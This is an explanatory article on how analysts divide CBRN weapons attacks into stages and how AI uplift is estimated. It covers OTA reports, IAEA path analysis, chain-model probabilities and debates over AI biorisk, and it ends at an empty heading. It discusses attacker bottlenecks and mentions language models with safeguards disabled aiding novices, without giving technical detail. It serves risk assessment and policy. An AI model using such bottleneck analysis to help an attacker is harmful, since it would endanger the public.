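# Attack-stage models in weapons proliferation analysis and AI uplift assessment

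## What an attack-stage decomposition is

An attack-stage decomposition divides a weapons attack into the steps an attacker must complete, from the first idea to the use of the weapon. Proliferation analysts developed such divisions for state programmes well before language models existed. In the 2020s, AI developers and outside evaluators adopted the method to judge how much a model would help someone carry out such an attack. OpenAI used its own version with five stages.

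The weapons considered here are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Chemical weapons poison their victims, and biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms make, to cause disease or death. Radiological weapons harm through radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons harm through the energy of fission or fusion. The older term "weapons of mass destruction" means much the same thing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2019), a statement of US military doctrine, reserves the term for CBRN weapons that can cause mass casualties or very great destruction, and excludes the missile or vehicle if it is separate from the weapon. It still counts delivery systems among the activities that lead from intent to use. A decomposition has to cover more than the weapon as defined, because an attacker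 must do more than build it.

### The five stages

Five stages recur in the literature under slightly different names. Bajema and Zarka (2025) call them research and development, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study that drew on a survey, interviews and a workshop with weapons experts. Studies of AI misuse usually start with "ideation" instead. The simplest way to tell the stages apart is by what the attacker has at the start and end of each.

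1. Ideation starts with a motive and ends with a choice of weapon and target and a plan for reaching it. In a state programme, where the stage goes by the name of research and development, it also ends with new technical knowledge.
2. Acquisition starts with the plan. It ends when the attacker has the source materials, equipment and premises that the plan calls for.
3. Production starts with those materials and ends with the harmful agent, or the nuclear material, in the quantity that the attack requires.
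4. Weaponization starts with the agent or material and ends with something fit for delivery to a target.
5. Delivery starts with a finished weapon and ends with its use.

The boundaries between stages are conventions, and authors place them to suit their purpose. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a guide for policymakers, Batalis (2024) combines production and weaponization into one step of physical handling, because the distinction that matters to her is between planning and physical work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff start earlier, with intent, and give expertise its own heading. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) has the finest division, splitting a bacterial attack into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Several of its categories, such as target selection and operational security (not getting caught),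 have little to do with biology.

These choices affect what people conclude about AI. Suppose a chatbot helps someone think through the logistics of a release. Batalis counts that as information-gathering and puts it under planning, whereas Bajema and Zarka list AI help with planning a delivery under delivery. Two analysts could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about which stage it helps with, so a claim such as "AI helps mainly at the early stages" is hard to assess without knowing which list of stages it uses.

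### How the division differs by weapon type

No single list fits all four kinds of weapon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) needed three when they asked non-experts to write attack plans on paper for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The table shows their lists beside the barriers that Bajema and Zarka consider most important.

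| Weapon type | Steps after the choice of agent and target (Gupta and colleagues) | Main barriers (Bajema and Zarka) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Acquisition, transportation, border crossing, personal protection | Obtaining and processing fissile material |
| Radiological | Acquisition, production, deployment, protection and evasion of defences | Outside their study |
| Chemical | Acquisition, production, weaponization, deployment, protection and evasion of defences | Obtaining ingredients in quantity, safe handling, hands-on skill |
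| Biological | Same steps as chemical | Controlled access to dangerous materials, hands-on skill, the unpredictability of living organisms |

The nuclear row has no production or weaponization stage because the participants played a smuggler moving existing nuclear material, and the exercise ended with its transfer. A list for a government that makes its own material would be quite different. A stage list therefore depends on the attacker and their aim as much as on the type of weapon.

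In either version, the main difficulty is the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Bajema and Zarka describe acquiring and processing it as the fundamental challenge of a nuclear programme. That stage is therefore the standard example of a bottleneck, meaning the stage whose difficulty most limits the chance of completing the whole attack. The chemical and biological rows have no barrier that stands out so clearly, which is one reason experts argue more about AI's effect there.

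### Stage lists and chain models

Analysts use the same division into stages in two ways, and conflating them causes much confusion. A stage list uses the decomposition as a checklist, without probabilities. In a chain model, the analyst gives each stage a probability of success and multiplies the probabilities to estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) contains a typical stage list. It names six stages of biological risk (ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification) and notes the kind of help a language model might give at each. An evaluator can use such a list to check that the tests cover the whole attack and do not all cluster around laboratory questions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) aims more ambitiously for an overall figure, which a checklist cannot provide. It adopts a six-step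 method in which analysts define a scenario, build a risk model, quantify the risk without AI, choose indicators, estimate what AI adds, and combine the results.

An objection to one use often does not apply to the other. One example is the complaint that real attacks do not proceed in a straight line. Ten biosecurity experts who reviewed a draft by Ackerman and colleagues objected that the process had feedback loops and alternative pathways, so Ackerman and colleagues chose the word "schema" over the more usual "chain". This is a serious problem for a chain model, because an attacker who can repeat a failed step has a better chance of completing it than one who gets a single try, and an alternative route needs its own calculation. It matters little for a stage list. Batalis draws her steps in a line and concedes that real attackers can backtrack, repeat steps or change their order, but she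 points out that the safeguards she attaches to the steps apply in any order. Ackerman and colleagues likewise kept their division into stages when they dropped the word "chain".

The complaint that nobody has good data on the probabilities also applies only to the chain model. A missing stage harms both the list and the chain model. The user of a list can add the stage, but a chain model that omits a real hurdle gives too high a chance of success until someone notices.

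One weakness of stage lists is that they don't weight the stages by importance. A finding that a model can assist at four of the six stages can sound alarming but mean little if the other two determine whether the attack happens. Chain models are meant to fix this, but they require numerical inputs.

### Uplift and baseline

An AI model's help at a stage is measured as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The baseline for this comparison is the tools and information the person has without the model, usually an internet search.

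A weak baseline makes any AI model look more powerful than it is, as an invented example shows. A hundred students each get a lawnmower engine that will not start, a workshop manual and an internet connection, and by evening forty have the engine running. Another hundred students of similar skill get the same things plus an AI model, and fifty-five succeed. The uplift is the difference between the groups, fifteen percentage points, which cannot be worked out from the second group's result alone. If the first group had worked without the manual and the internet and only ten had succeeded, the difference would have been forty-five points, but thirty of those would have been due to the manual and the internet.

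Gupta and colleagues similarly define uplift as a relative increase in capability over what other public sources make possible, and they gave their comparison group a conventional search engine. Ackerman and colleagues instead define it as the degree to which a model outperforms another information tool on a set of tasks, which compares tools rather than people. A model may answer questions about engines better than a search engine does without making the students' engines run any more often. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI makes an already skilled group or state more capable. The distinction between novices and experts is useful, but the definition given above covers both, provided that one says whose uplift is meant.

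### Correct answers without uplift

A model can answer every question about a stage correctly and still give no uplift there, most often because the answers were already available. Ackerman and colleagues argue that a model that accurately repeats what is on the web and in the scientific literature is unlikely to change anyone's ability to acquire or use a biological weapon. They make an exception for a model that finds or assembles the information far faster than a person could with a search engine, because the time saved is itself a form of uplift.

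The person may also know the answer already. A student who grew up in a repair shop learns nothing from a sound explanation of a carburettor. Similarly, Ackerman and colleagues write that information that would greatly help a low-skilled terrorist may be worthless to a scientist in a state weapons programme.

Other obstacles are practical, and more information does not remove them. If the engine needs a part that no shop will sell to the student, even a perfect diagnosis will not get it running. Bajema and Zarka put equipment, supply chains and hands-on skill in this category. Many of the experts they interviewed went further, saying that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice. This is a plausible judgement, not an experimental result, and it leaves open the case of someone who has decent practical skill in a neighbouring field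 but lacks specific knowledge.

Measurements show that a model can give good answers without providing material uplift. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, 527 teams of non-experts wrote attack plans with or without a pre-release model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which teams had used it. The specialists also rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases, 68 per cent of the radiological, 26 per cent of the nuclear and 19 per cent of the biological, all above the study's threshold of 10 per cent. But the plans improved enough to count as material uplift only in the radiological domain. The chemical and radiological ratings were nearly identical, so one could not have predicted the difference in uplift from the quality of the answers.

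The negative findings do not rule out a smaller real effect. The study's test for material uplift required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. The grades also measure only planning, since nobody carried out any plan. After the positive finding, Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the test was repeated.

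### Which stage limits the attacker

An attack-stage decomposition is meant to identify which stages limit an attacker and whether a new technology makes them easier. Bajema and Zarka stress that successful proliferation requires mastery of every stage, so help with the early stages is not enough. In the nuclear case, they expect AI to assist with design and simulation but conclude that it does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a programme, because design and simulation are not the bottleneck. Even a very good model can add little at a stage that most attackers would pass without it.

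Governments can use the same reasoning to decide where to put controls. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, already treated the steps that are hard to master without outside help as the best places to stop a programme.

The bottleneck stage depends on the attacker. For a small terrorist cell, Ackerman and colleagues see the risk from AI mainly as help with obtaining and weaponizing any agent at all. For a state, the risk may be help with producing agents at industrial scale or developing new ones. An evaluation that does not specify the attacker therefore cannot show whether the model made the bottleneck stage easier.

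Analysts agree that AI helps more with some stages than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that assistance from general-purpose models varies across the stages of weapons development, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that language models help mainly in the first stage and in the informational parts of the third. Analysts disagree about whether AI helps with the bottleneck. Bajema and Zarka thought in 2025 that it mostly did not, because physical work and practical skill remained the main barriers, but they expected advances in robotics to weaken that argument.

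An attack-stage decomposition assumes that the attacker follows a known route. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. It treats AI as mainly making certain steps of an existing pathway easier, because there had not yet been credible claims of models suggesting unknown pathways.

The stages also describe an attacker's capability rather than intent. Bajema and Zarka regard intent as the decisive factor and criticize the literature on AI and biology for neglecting it. Ackerman and colleagues do not think the two are fully separate. They made the decision to seek a biological weapon a category of their schema because access to a capable model might raise an attacker's confidence and so make an attempt more likely, whether or not the model actually helps later.

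## How proliferation analysts divided weapons programmes into stages

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, published two reports that compared nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and broke each into its parts. Two Senate committees had requested the reports, with the backing of three others. The Soviet Union had just broken up, leaving nuclear weapons in four successor states, and inspectors in Iraq had uncovered a nuclear programme, much of which Western intelligence had missed.

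The first report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), covered what the weapons do, what their spread would mean and which policies might slow it. The second, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, was its technical companion. In the foreword to the second report, the Office wrote that controlling these weapons depends on how hard they are to make and how easily others can detect the attempt. Both reports were about countries. They occasionally mention smaller groups as a concern, but their estimates of difficulty assume a government with a budget, an industrial base and a workforce.

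### The table of technical hurdles

The technical analysis starts from a table with a column for each type of weapon and eight rows. The first six cover producing the nuclear material or harmful agent: feed materials, personnel, design knowledge, equipment, building and running a plant, and overall cost. The last two cover design and equipment for weaponization. The table therefore has only two stages, and most of its rows are things a programme needs to complete them. The report covers delivery systems in a separate part.

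Each row compares how the three programmes depend on one kind of resource. In the personnel row, a nuclear programme needs a wide mix of specialists and the skill to coordinate their work, whereas the other two draw on professions that civilian industry already employs. The equipment row raises the problem of dual use, meaning that the same item has both civilian and military purposes. Most of the equipment for the other two programmes has many civilian uses, while machinery for producing nuclear material has few.

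The hurdles in the nuclear column cluster in production, and the Office of Technology Assessment called the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material the greatest single obstacle for most countries. In the biological column, it placed the principal challenge at weaponization. The cost row lists about $200 million for the cheapest openly built route to one nuclear bomb a year, and 10 to 50 times as much for a larger, secret programme, with no assurance that it would succeed or stay hidden. Because the second programme is both larger and secret, the difference between the two figures is not the cost of secrecy alone.

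The entries are verbal judgements such as "difficult" or "widely available", which makes the table a stage list and not a chain model.

### Stages as places to intervene

Governments could act at each stage, most directly through export controls. The Office's rule was to target the steps that are hard to master without help, which made steps that rely on common knowledge and equipment poor targets. Groups of supplier countries already worked on this basis: the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear technology, the Australia Group for materials useful in chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles.

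Supercomputers were among the most advanced machines a country could sell, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that strict limits on their export would matter little compared with limits on the technology for producing nuclear material, because a first weapon design did not depend on these machines. Bajema and Zarka's later argument about AI in nuclear programmes has the same form.

The Office thought export controls could deny states the easiest or most direct routes to weapons, which would raise the cost of a programme and give other policies more time to work. It did not expect the controls to stop the spread of general technical ability.

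Analysts also used the stages to look for signs of a programme, which they call signatures. A difficult step is not necessarily a visible one, and a chemical programme may contain several and still look much like an ordinary factory from outside. The table below summarizes the Office's view of which signs might reveal a programme.

| Programme | What might reveal it | Why the sign can mislead or fail |
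|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Production of the material; any facility handling such material outside inspection | A large part of Iraq's programme still went unnoticed |
| Chemical | The agent itself, or the full set of its breakdown products, in samples from a site | Civilian plants are far more numerous and use much of the same equipment |
| Biological | Some weaponization activities; unusual secrecy | Vaccine research needs the same basic knowledge and techniques |
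| Ballistic missile | Flight tests | Civilian space launches develop much of the same technology |

A plant that could make chemical weapons usually exists to make something else, so the Office stated, "Intent cannot be inferred directly from capability."

The third use was inspection. The Office warned that if inspectors watch one point, even one they believe to be a crucial chokepoint, a cheating government can put all its effort into defeating them there. It recommended overlapping inspections, declarations and notifications, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. A hard stage is still a good place to apply pressure, but this warning qualifies the usual advice to concentrate on the bottleneck.

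### Acquisition path analysis

A single sequence of stages leaves out alternative routes to a weapon. The Office had cautioned that a new chemical programme would not necessarily follow the production route the United States once used. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, developed a method to address this problem.

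The IAEA began with something like a checklist. In the 1980s its staff studied how a state might divert material from an inspected facility and how long it would then take to convert the material for a weapon. They turned the results into a list of inspection activities for each type of facility, but the list didn't include the purposes of the activities. In its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency conceded that its work had come to focus more on completing the listed activities than on achieving their purposes.

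Acquisition path analysis considers the state as a whole. For a country whose agreement with the agency covers all its peaceful nuclear activities, analysts map every technically plausible path to material suitable for a weapon. They divide each path into steps and set an objective for detecting each one. The agency's example is a country that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. One path has four steps, so inspectors have four things to detect: missing material at the plant, misuse of the reactor, and the activity at each of two hidden sites. A country with different facilities would have a different set of paths.

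Mapping many paths matters because a single path would not show which obstacles block all of them. Suppose a traveller can choose between two roads for the first leg of a journey and three for the second, which makes six routes. Closing one of the three later roads still leaves four routes, but closing a bridge that every route crosses stops the journey. Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015), in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA’s State-Level Concept*, proposed a formal version of this mapping in which analysts model the possible paths as a network, analyse the network, and then make a strategic assessment.

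The method is now routine. By the end of 2022, the IAEA had used it to draw up inspection approaches for 133 states, according to the agency's *Development of a Safeguards approach*. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026) describe Pathfinder, a software tool that the agency developed to make this work more consistent across countries. Consistency matters because the agency has promised to treat states with the same type of agreement equally.

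The agency also limits the analysis to nuclear material, leaving out weaponization and any judgement about whether a state intends to follow a path. Leaving out weaponization matters relatively little while material remains the main obstacle. A chemical or biological version that stopped at production would miss much more, because having an agent is still some way short of having a usable weapon. If the agency had to judge intent, and so accuse a state of wanting a bomb before analysing its facilities, it would find it hard to carry out inspections.

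### From states to terrorist groups

The religious group Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and the anthrax letters in the United States in 2001 drew analysts' attention to much smaller organizations. Between the two attacks, the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, published a report called *Combating Terrorism* (1999). *Combating Terrorism* examined how hard it would be for terrorists to acquire, process, improvise and disseminate chemical and biological agents. "Improvise" has no counterpart among the rows of the 1993 table. The report still dealt with large attacks, which might cause at least 1,000 casualties.

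The Gilmore Commission, an official advisory panel, objected to that emphasis the same year. It said US policy concentrated on rare, enormous attacks and assumed that preparing for them would also prepare the country for smaller, more likely ones. Shea and Gottron (2004) addressed this objection in *Small-scale Terrorist Attacks Using Chemical and Biological Agents*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. They adapted the Office of Technology Assessment's account of state chemical and biological programmes to a terrorist group planning a limited attack.

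The redrawn diagrams are shorter because Shea and Gottron removed several requirements that make a state programme difficult: long storage life, mass production, an optimized system for large-scale dissemination, and rigorous protection for the people doing the work. They argued that a group with modest aims and little concern for its members' safety might not need them, but acknowledged that cutting these steps makes a given amount of agent less effective.

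Scale accounts for most of the cuts, because an army needs much larger quantities than a small group. Shea and Gottron thought scale also explained part of a long-running dispute among experts. Those who called such weapons very hard to develop tended to have thousands of deaths in mind, while those who called them easier were often thinking of small attacks. But experts also disagreed about how difficult particular tasks were, regardless of scale.

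Shea and Gottron's shorter diagram also assumes a group with adequate training and reasonable funds but no state sponsor. It doesn't estimate how many groups fit this description. Removing a box from the diagram also doesn't make the remaining stages easier.

States and small groups also face different problems with secrecy. A state has a lot to hide, and the Office of Technology Assessment had noted that hiding it can rule out a programme's simplest options and add to its hazards. A small group has no test range or military units for a satellite to photograph, but it is subject to the laws and police of the country it operates in. Shea and Gottron point out that makeshift chemical production raises the risk of discovery and of accidental exposure. Many of the policies designed for states are also less effective against small groups. The 1993 reports relied on inspections, diplomatic penalties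 and rewards for restraint, all of which presuppose a government that has signed an agreement or wants something from other states.

The largest change was in what counts as success. A military planner wants a weapon that survives storage, acts in time and fits into a battle plan, often against soldiers with protective equipment. A terrorist group may want disruption or publicity, which a weapon that meets none of these military requirements might still provide. Shea and Gottron observe that attackers had not always chosen these weapons for the number of people they could kill. Saying that an attacker "failed" at some stage therefore means little unless the analyst specifies the attacker's goal.

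### Scoring agents by their attributes

After shortening the diagrams, Shea and Gottron scored individual agents on attributes, but did not estimate the chance of completing the steps in them. The four attributes for chemicals were ease of acquisition, effect on public health, resistance to medical treatment, and ease of dissemination. The biological version also considered factors such as whether people could receive protection in advance. Each attribute got a plus, a minus or an intermediate mark, depending on whether it favoured or hindered terrorist use.

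Only the acquisition and dissemination attributes correspond to stages. The health attributes measure what would happen after an attack, and production has no column of its own because the framework treats it as one way of acquiring an agent. The framework suited its purpose of helping Congress decide where to spend money on countermeasures, since a medicine can be worth funding even if it does nothing to stop an attack.

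Shea and Gottron gave all attributes equal weight because they had no information to justify different weights. They sorted entries by the number of minuses, then by the number of intermediate marks, rather than adding up the marks. Suppose one entry has three pluses and a minus, and another has four intermediate marks. If a plus counts as one point, an intermediate mark as zero and a minus as minus one, adding the marks would rank the first entry higher, with two points to the second's zero. Shea and Gottron's rule ranks the second higher because it has no minus. They reasoned that a terrorist might prefer a mediocre option without serious barriers to an excellent one with a barrier that could stop the attack.

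This expresses the idea of a bottleneck without probabilities. Its flaw is that a minus under treatment counts as much as a minus under acquisition, even though an attacker who cannot obtain an agent cannot attack, while treatment only helps victims once an attack has taken place. The authors also said that a group with special expertise might weigh the attributes differently, and that sorting by the favourable marks would change some positions. The Department of Homeland Security later assigned probabilities to the steps, using a branching diagram called an event tree.

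### What the stages leave out

Shea and Gottron distinguished vulnerability, threat and risk, which people often confuse. Vulnerability is the impact an event could have, given existing protection. Threat is the probability that the event will occur, which depends on both capability and intention. Risk combines the two. Shea and Gottron criticized well-known exercises, such as a simulated smallpox attack called Dark Winter, for showing vulnerability but not whether any terrorist would choose such an attack. They acknowledged that their own framework also left out the motives of particular groups.

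Groups may forgo a weapon largely because of motive, even where a stage list suggests that technical difficulty stopped them. According to a Congressional Research Service report (2003) on terrorists' motivations, most terrorist groups had avoided chemical and biological weapons partly because they lacked the expertise and partly because they did not want to alienate their own supporters. A stage list includes only the first reason, and the second would remain even if a new technology supplied the expertise.

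The fullest case for putting motive first concerns states. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Cross and Carus dispute the view that advances in biology will push governments into building biological weapons. They call this view technological determinism, the belief that what technology makes possible will happen regardless of politics, money or institutions. They count only about two dozen countries that have had organized biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. The number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government attributed offensive programmes to Russia and North Korea and raised concerns about Iran and China. Even counting all four, the number has fallen well below its peak while biology has advanced enormously.

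Cross and Carus give the greatest weight to military utility. They note that states have hardly ever used these weapons in war, and identify only one large-scale case, Japan's use of them against China during the Second World War. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons. Cross and Carus think this lack of usefulness explains the record better than moral revulsion does, because governments readily give up weapons they do not value.

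Some programmes began for bureaucratic reasons. Influential scientists, among them Frederick Banting in Canada and Paul Fildes in Britain, pressed their governments to start work with only a vague idea of how an army would use the results. In some programmes, the search for a military purpose started only after the work had begun. US officials cited intelligence about German activity when they started their wartime programme, but Cross and Carus think this poor intelligence was a justification for the decision rather than its cause. In other countries, the security services ran small programmes for assassinations, which have little to do with battlefield performance.

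There are reasons to be cautious about this account. The count of programmes depends on intelligence, and Cross and Carus describe how badly Western agencies underestimated the Japanese and Soviet efforts. They also say that small covert programmes are largely undetectable, which weakens the inference that few exist. They treat the absence of known use since the 2001 letters as further evidence of low interest. However, Shea and Gottron list letters containing a toxin that were sent to the White House in 2003 and the Senate in 2004, and Cross and Carus's definition of biological weapons includes toxins. These incidents were tiny and do not show that any government has become interested in biological weapons.

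The main dispute is whether technology could change how useful these weapons are. If governments rejected them because they were unreliable and hard to control, an advance that made them more reliable might change that decision. Cross and Carus accept that capabilities can shape intent, but they see no sign that recent science has altered the reasons for restraint. Their evidence is good against the claim that easier technology automatically produces more programmes, though it is a weaker basis for forecasting, because past decisions cannot show how governments would respond to a weapon they had never had.

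The historical record still limits what analysts can infer from a stage list. An analyst who updated the biological column of the 1993 table every few years would have recorded advances in laboratory methods and might have expected the number of state programmes to grow, but the known number did not. The table could also lead an analyst to underestimate a threat. Shea and Gottron reported that many analysts saw the taboo weakening among newer terrorist groups, whose supporters were harder to identify and whose political aims were less clear. Such a group might attempt an attack that an older group with the same skills would have refused, yet the table would be the same for both.

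## How stage probabilities combine

A chain model replaces judgements such as "difficult" with probabilities and multiplies them. The chance of completing an attack is the chance of completing the first stage, times the chance of completing the second given success at the first, times the chance of completing the third given success at both, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, the rule is exact as long as each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier stages. The doubtful assumptions are in the probabilities analysts choose.

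A hypothetical attacker whose chances of success at the five stages are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 has an overall chance of 0.003, the product of the five. This is only three in a thousand, even though no single stage has a chance below 0.2. If a new tool doubles the chance at any one stage, the overall chance doubles to 0.006.

Some stages have more room for improvement than others, though. A probability cannot exceed 1, so making a stage with probability 0.5 certain only doubles the total probability, while making a stage with probability 0.2 certain multiplies it by five. The least likely stage is a bottleneck because the total cannot exceed that stage's probability, however easy the other stages become.

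Small improvements also compound. If a tool raised every stage's probability in the example by a fifth of its value, the overall probability would be about 2.5 times as high. A stage with a probability of 20 per cent would rise to 24 per cent, a change that a test of that stage alone could easily miss.

### Why multiplying averages goes wrong

The condition "given that the earlier stages succeeded" is easy to forget. If an analyst asks experts how often groups manage each stage, the experts may give an average over all groups. But groups that reach a late stage have already got through the early ones, so they are likely to be more capable than average.

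Suppose that 10,000 groups attempt an attack with five stages. One group in ten is capable and has a 0.9 chance of passing each stage, while the others have a 0.1 chance. The average chance per stage is 0.18. Raising that to the fifth power gives about 0.0002, or two successful groups. The share that actually succeeds is about 0.059, or 590 groups, which is about 300 times as many. The table shows why the two results differ.

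| Stage | Capable groups that reach it | Other groups that reach it | Share of these groups that complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 18% |
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 3 | 810 | 90 | 82% |
| 4 | 729 | 9 | 89% |
| 5 | 656 | 1 | 90% |

The average of 0.18 is correct only for the first stage. By the third stage, nine in ten of the remaining groups are capable, so the chance of passing is much higher. Multiplying the percentages in the last column gives the correct overall probability.

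Multiplying average probabilities can also overstate the danger. Suppose half of all groups have a 0.9 chance at production but only a 0.1 chance at delivery, and the other half have the reverse. The average is 0.5 at both stages, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent, but only 9 per cent of groups would complete both. This happens when groups that are strong at one stage tend to be weak at another. If the same groups are strong at every stage, the averages understate the danger.

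An analyst can avoid much of the problem by calculating the total separately for each type of attacker, then weighting the results by the number of attackers of each type. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead uses the same probabilities for attackers of every level in its cyberattack model, and states that the model neglects correlation between stages.

Dividing attackers into types still leaves out how well they complete each stage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own models, where the chance of success at each step depends only on whether the previous step succeeded or failed. If two students both get a lawnmower engine running, but one engine stalls every few minutes, a pass-or-fail model gives them the same chance of mowing the field, even though the student with the stalling engine is less likely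 to succeed.

### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

Real attackers do not fall into two neat classes. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, instead gave them a continuous range of "power", which reflects skill and equipment. An attacker in their model must complete N steps. The chance that an attacker of power x completes a given step is

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 tanh(g(x − x₀))

Here x₀ is the difficulty of the step, g sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the attacker's power x, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1. p(x) is an S-shaped curve. Attackers with power far below x₀ almost always fail, those with power equal to x₀ have an even chance, and those with power far above x₀ almost always succeed. If the steps are equally difficult and independent, the chance of completing all N steps is p(x)ᴺ.

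The other part of the model is the number of attackers at each level of power. Sandberg and Nelson assumed a power law, in which the number falls by a constant factor each time power doubles, so weak attackers greatly outnumber strong ones. A successful attack is more likely to come from a weak attacker than a strong one only if the weak attackers' greater numbers outweigh their lower chance of success.

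In a simplified, invented case, ten strong attackers each have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each step, and 10,000 weak attackers each have a 0.2 chance. If all of them try, the expected numbers of successes are as follows.

| Number of steps | Successes by strong attackers | Successes by weak attackers | Weak attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 35% |
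| 4 | 6.6 | 16 | 71% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 80 | 92% |

Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their full model. When the chain is long, the perpetrator is likely to be a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As steps are removed, weak attackers quickly become the more likely perpetrators. In the invented case, removing a step multiplies the successes of weak attackers by five but those of powerful attackers by only 1.1.

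They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits an attacker. Suppose g is 1 and an attacker with power 5 faces three steps of difficulty 2 and one of difficulty 8. The attacker's chance is 99.8 per cent at each easy step but 0.25 per cent at the hard one, so the overall chance is also about 0.25 per cent. Removing an easy step barely changes this, but lowering the hard step's difficulty from 8 to 6 raises the overall chance to about 12 per cent.

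Sandberg and Nelson concluded that biosecurity policy should keep the steps difficult and hard to bypass. But they assumed the S-shaped curve and the power law without measuring them, so their model is more useful for comparing long chains with short ones than for predicting how many attacks will happen.

### Montague's hard step

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague argues that real-world testing is so much harder than the other steps that it changes the conclusion about who poses the threat. He considers only biological agents capable of causing a global catastrophe, which he believes must be new to the defenders and able to spread over large areas by themselves. How such an agent spreads depends almost entirely on the environment, so nobody can predict it from the agent's design, and he expects testing to be slow, difficult and expensive.

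Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times as difficult as the earlier ones. He concludes that only a well-resourced organization that set out to do harm could complete it. Governments should therefore rely less on restricting many people's access to biotechnology and more on intelligence about large, secret research programmes.

Montague presents his argument as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak attackers pose most of the danger. They found this only for short chains, and found the opposite for long ones. Their result on unequal steps also already implies that a single very hard step would rule out weak attackers. Montague adds the claim that such a step exists.

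He bases that claim on theory because, as he acknowledges, empirical data are lacking. No measurement supports the figures of tens of thousands or tens of millions. The argument also doesn't apply to smaller attacks with known agents, the kind Shea and Gottron considered.

Montague expects neither biotechnology nor AI to make the hard step easier, because the missing information has to come from the real world. If he is right, AI help with the other steps adds little to the risk of a global catastrophe. The hard step would also be the most important one to watch, since any technology that eased it would raise the risk far more than help with the other steps.

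### Is it enough to ease several steps?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research on language models and on AI tools for biology. They called for "whole-chain risk analysis", which would cover access to materials, specialist skills and laboratories as well as the information a model can provide. They argued that even if language models made information easier to get, an attack might remain unlikely because the attacker would still have to complete the other steps. They knew of no experiment that had examined how information from a language model relates to success at later steps. They also cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

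In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judged that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of them easier. Citing Sandberg and Nelson, they argued that this effectively shortens the chain of steps and so raises the chance of success.

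Qureshi and colleagues say that, in Peppin and colleagues' view, a biological tool must affect the chain as a whole to add meaningfully to the risk. This overstates the disagreement, because Peppin and colleagues asked analysts only to consider every step, not to show that AI helps with every step.

Under the product rule, an attacker with a 0.3 chance of success at each of seven steps has a total chance of about 0.0002. A tool that doubles the chance at four of the steps raises the total sixteenfold, to 0.0035, so Qureshi and colleagues are right that a tool can make a large difference without affecting every step. However, the attack still fails more than 99 times in 100. Even if the tool made all four steps certain to succeed, the other three would keep the total at 0.027. Peppin and colleagues are therefore also right that the chance of an attack may remain low.

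Now suppose that six of the steps each have a 0.9 chance of success and the seventh has a 0.001 chance. Making four of the easy steps certain raises the overall chance only from about 0.0005 to 0.0008. Qureshi and colleagues' argument fails here because the tool does not help with the step that stops almost everyone. An analyst who only counted the steps made easier would report four out of seven in both cases.

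Making a step easier has less effect than removing it from the chain, unless success at that step becomes certain. In the example where every step starts at 0.3, doubling the chance of success at four steps raises the overall probability as much as removing 2.3 steps would.

It is unclear which example is closer to reality. Qureshi and colleagues rated how plausible it was that ESM3 would make each step easier, but not how much easier, and they described their ratings as subjective. It is also unclear how much the model would help weak attackers, whose numbers matter most in Sandberg and Nelson's short chains. Qureshi and colleagues write that misusing ESM3 would take biological expertise, although they think a language model with its safeguards disabled could supply some of what a novice lacks.

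### An event tree for bioterrorism

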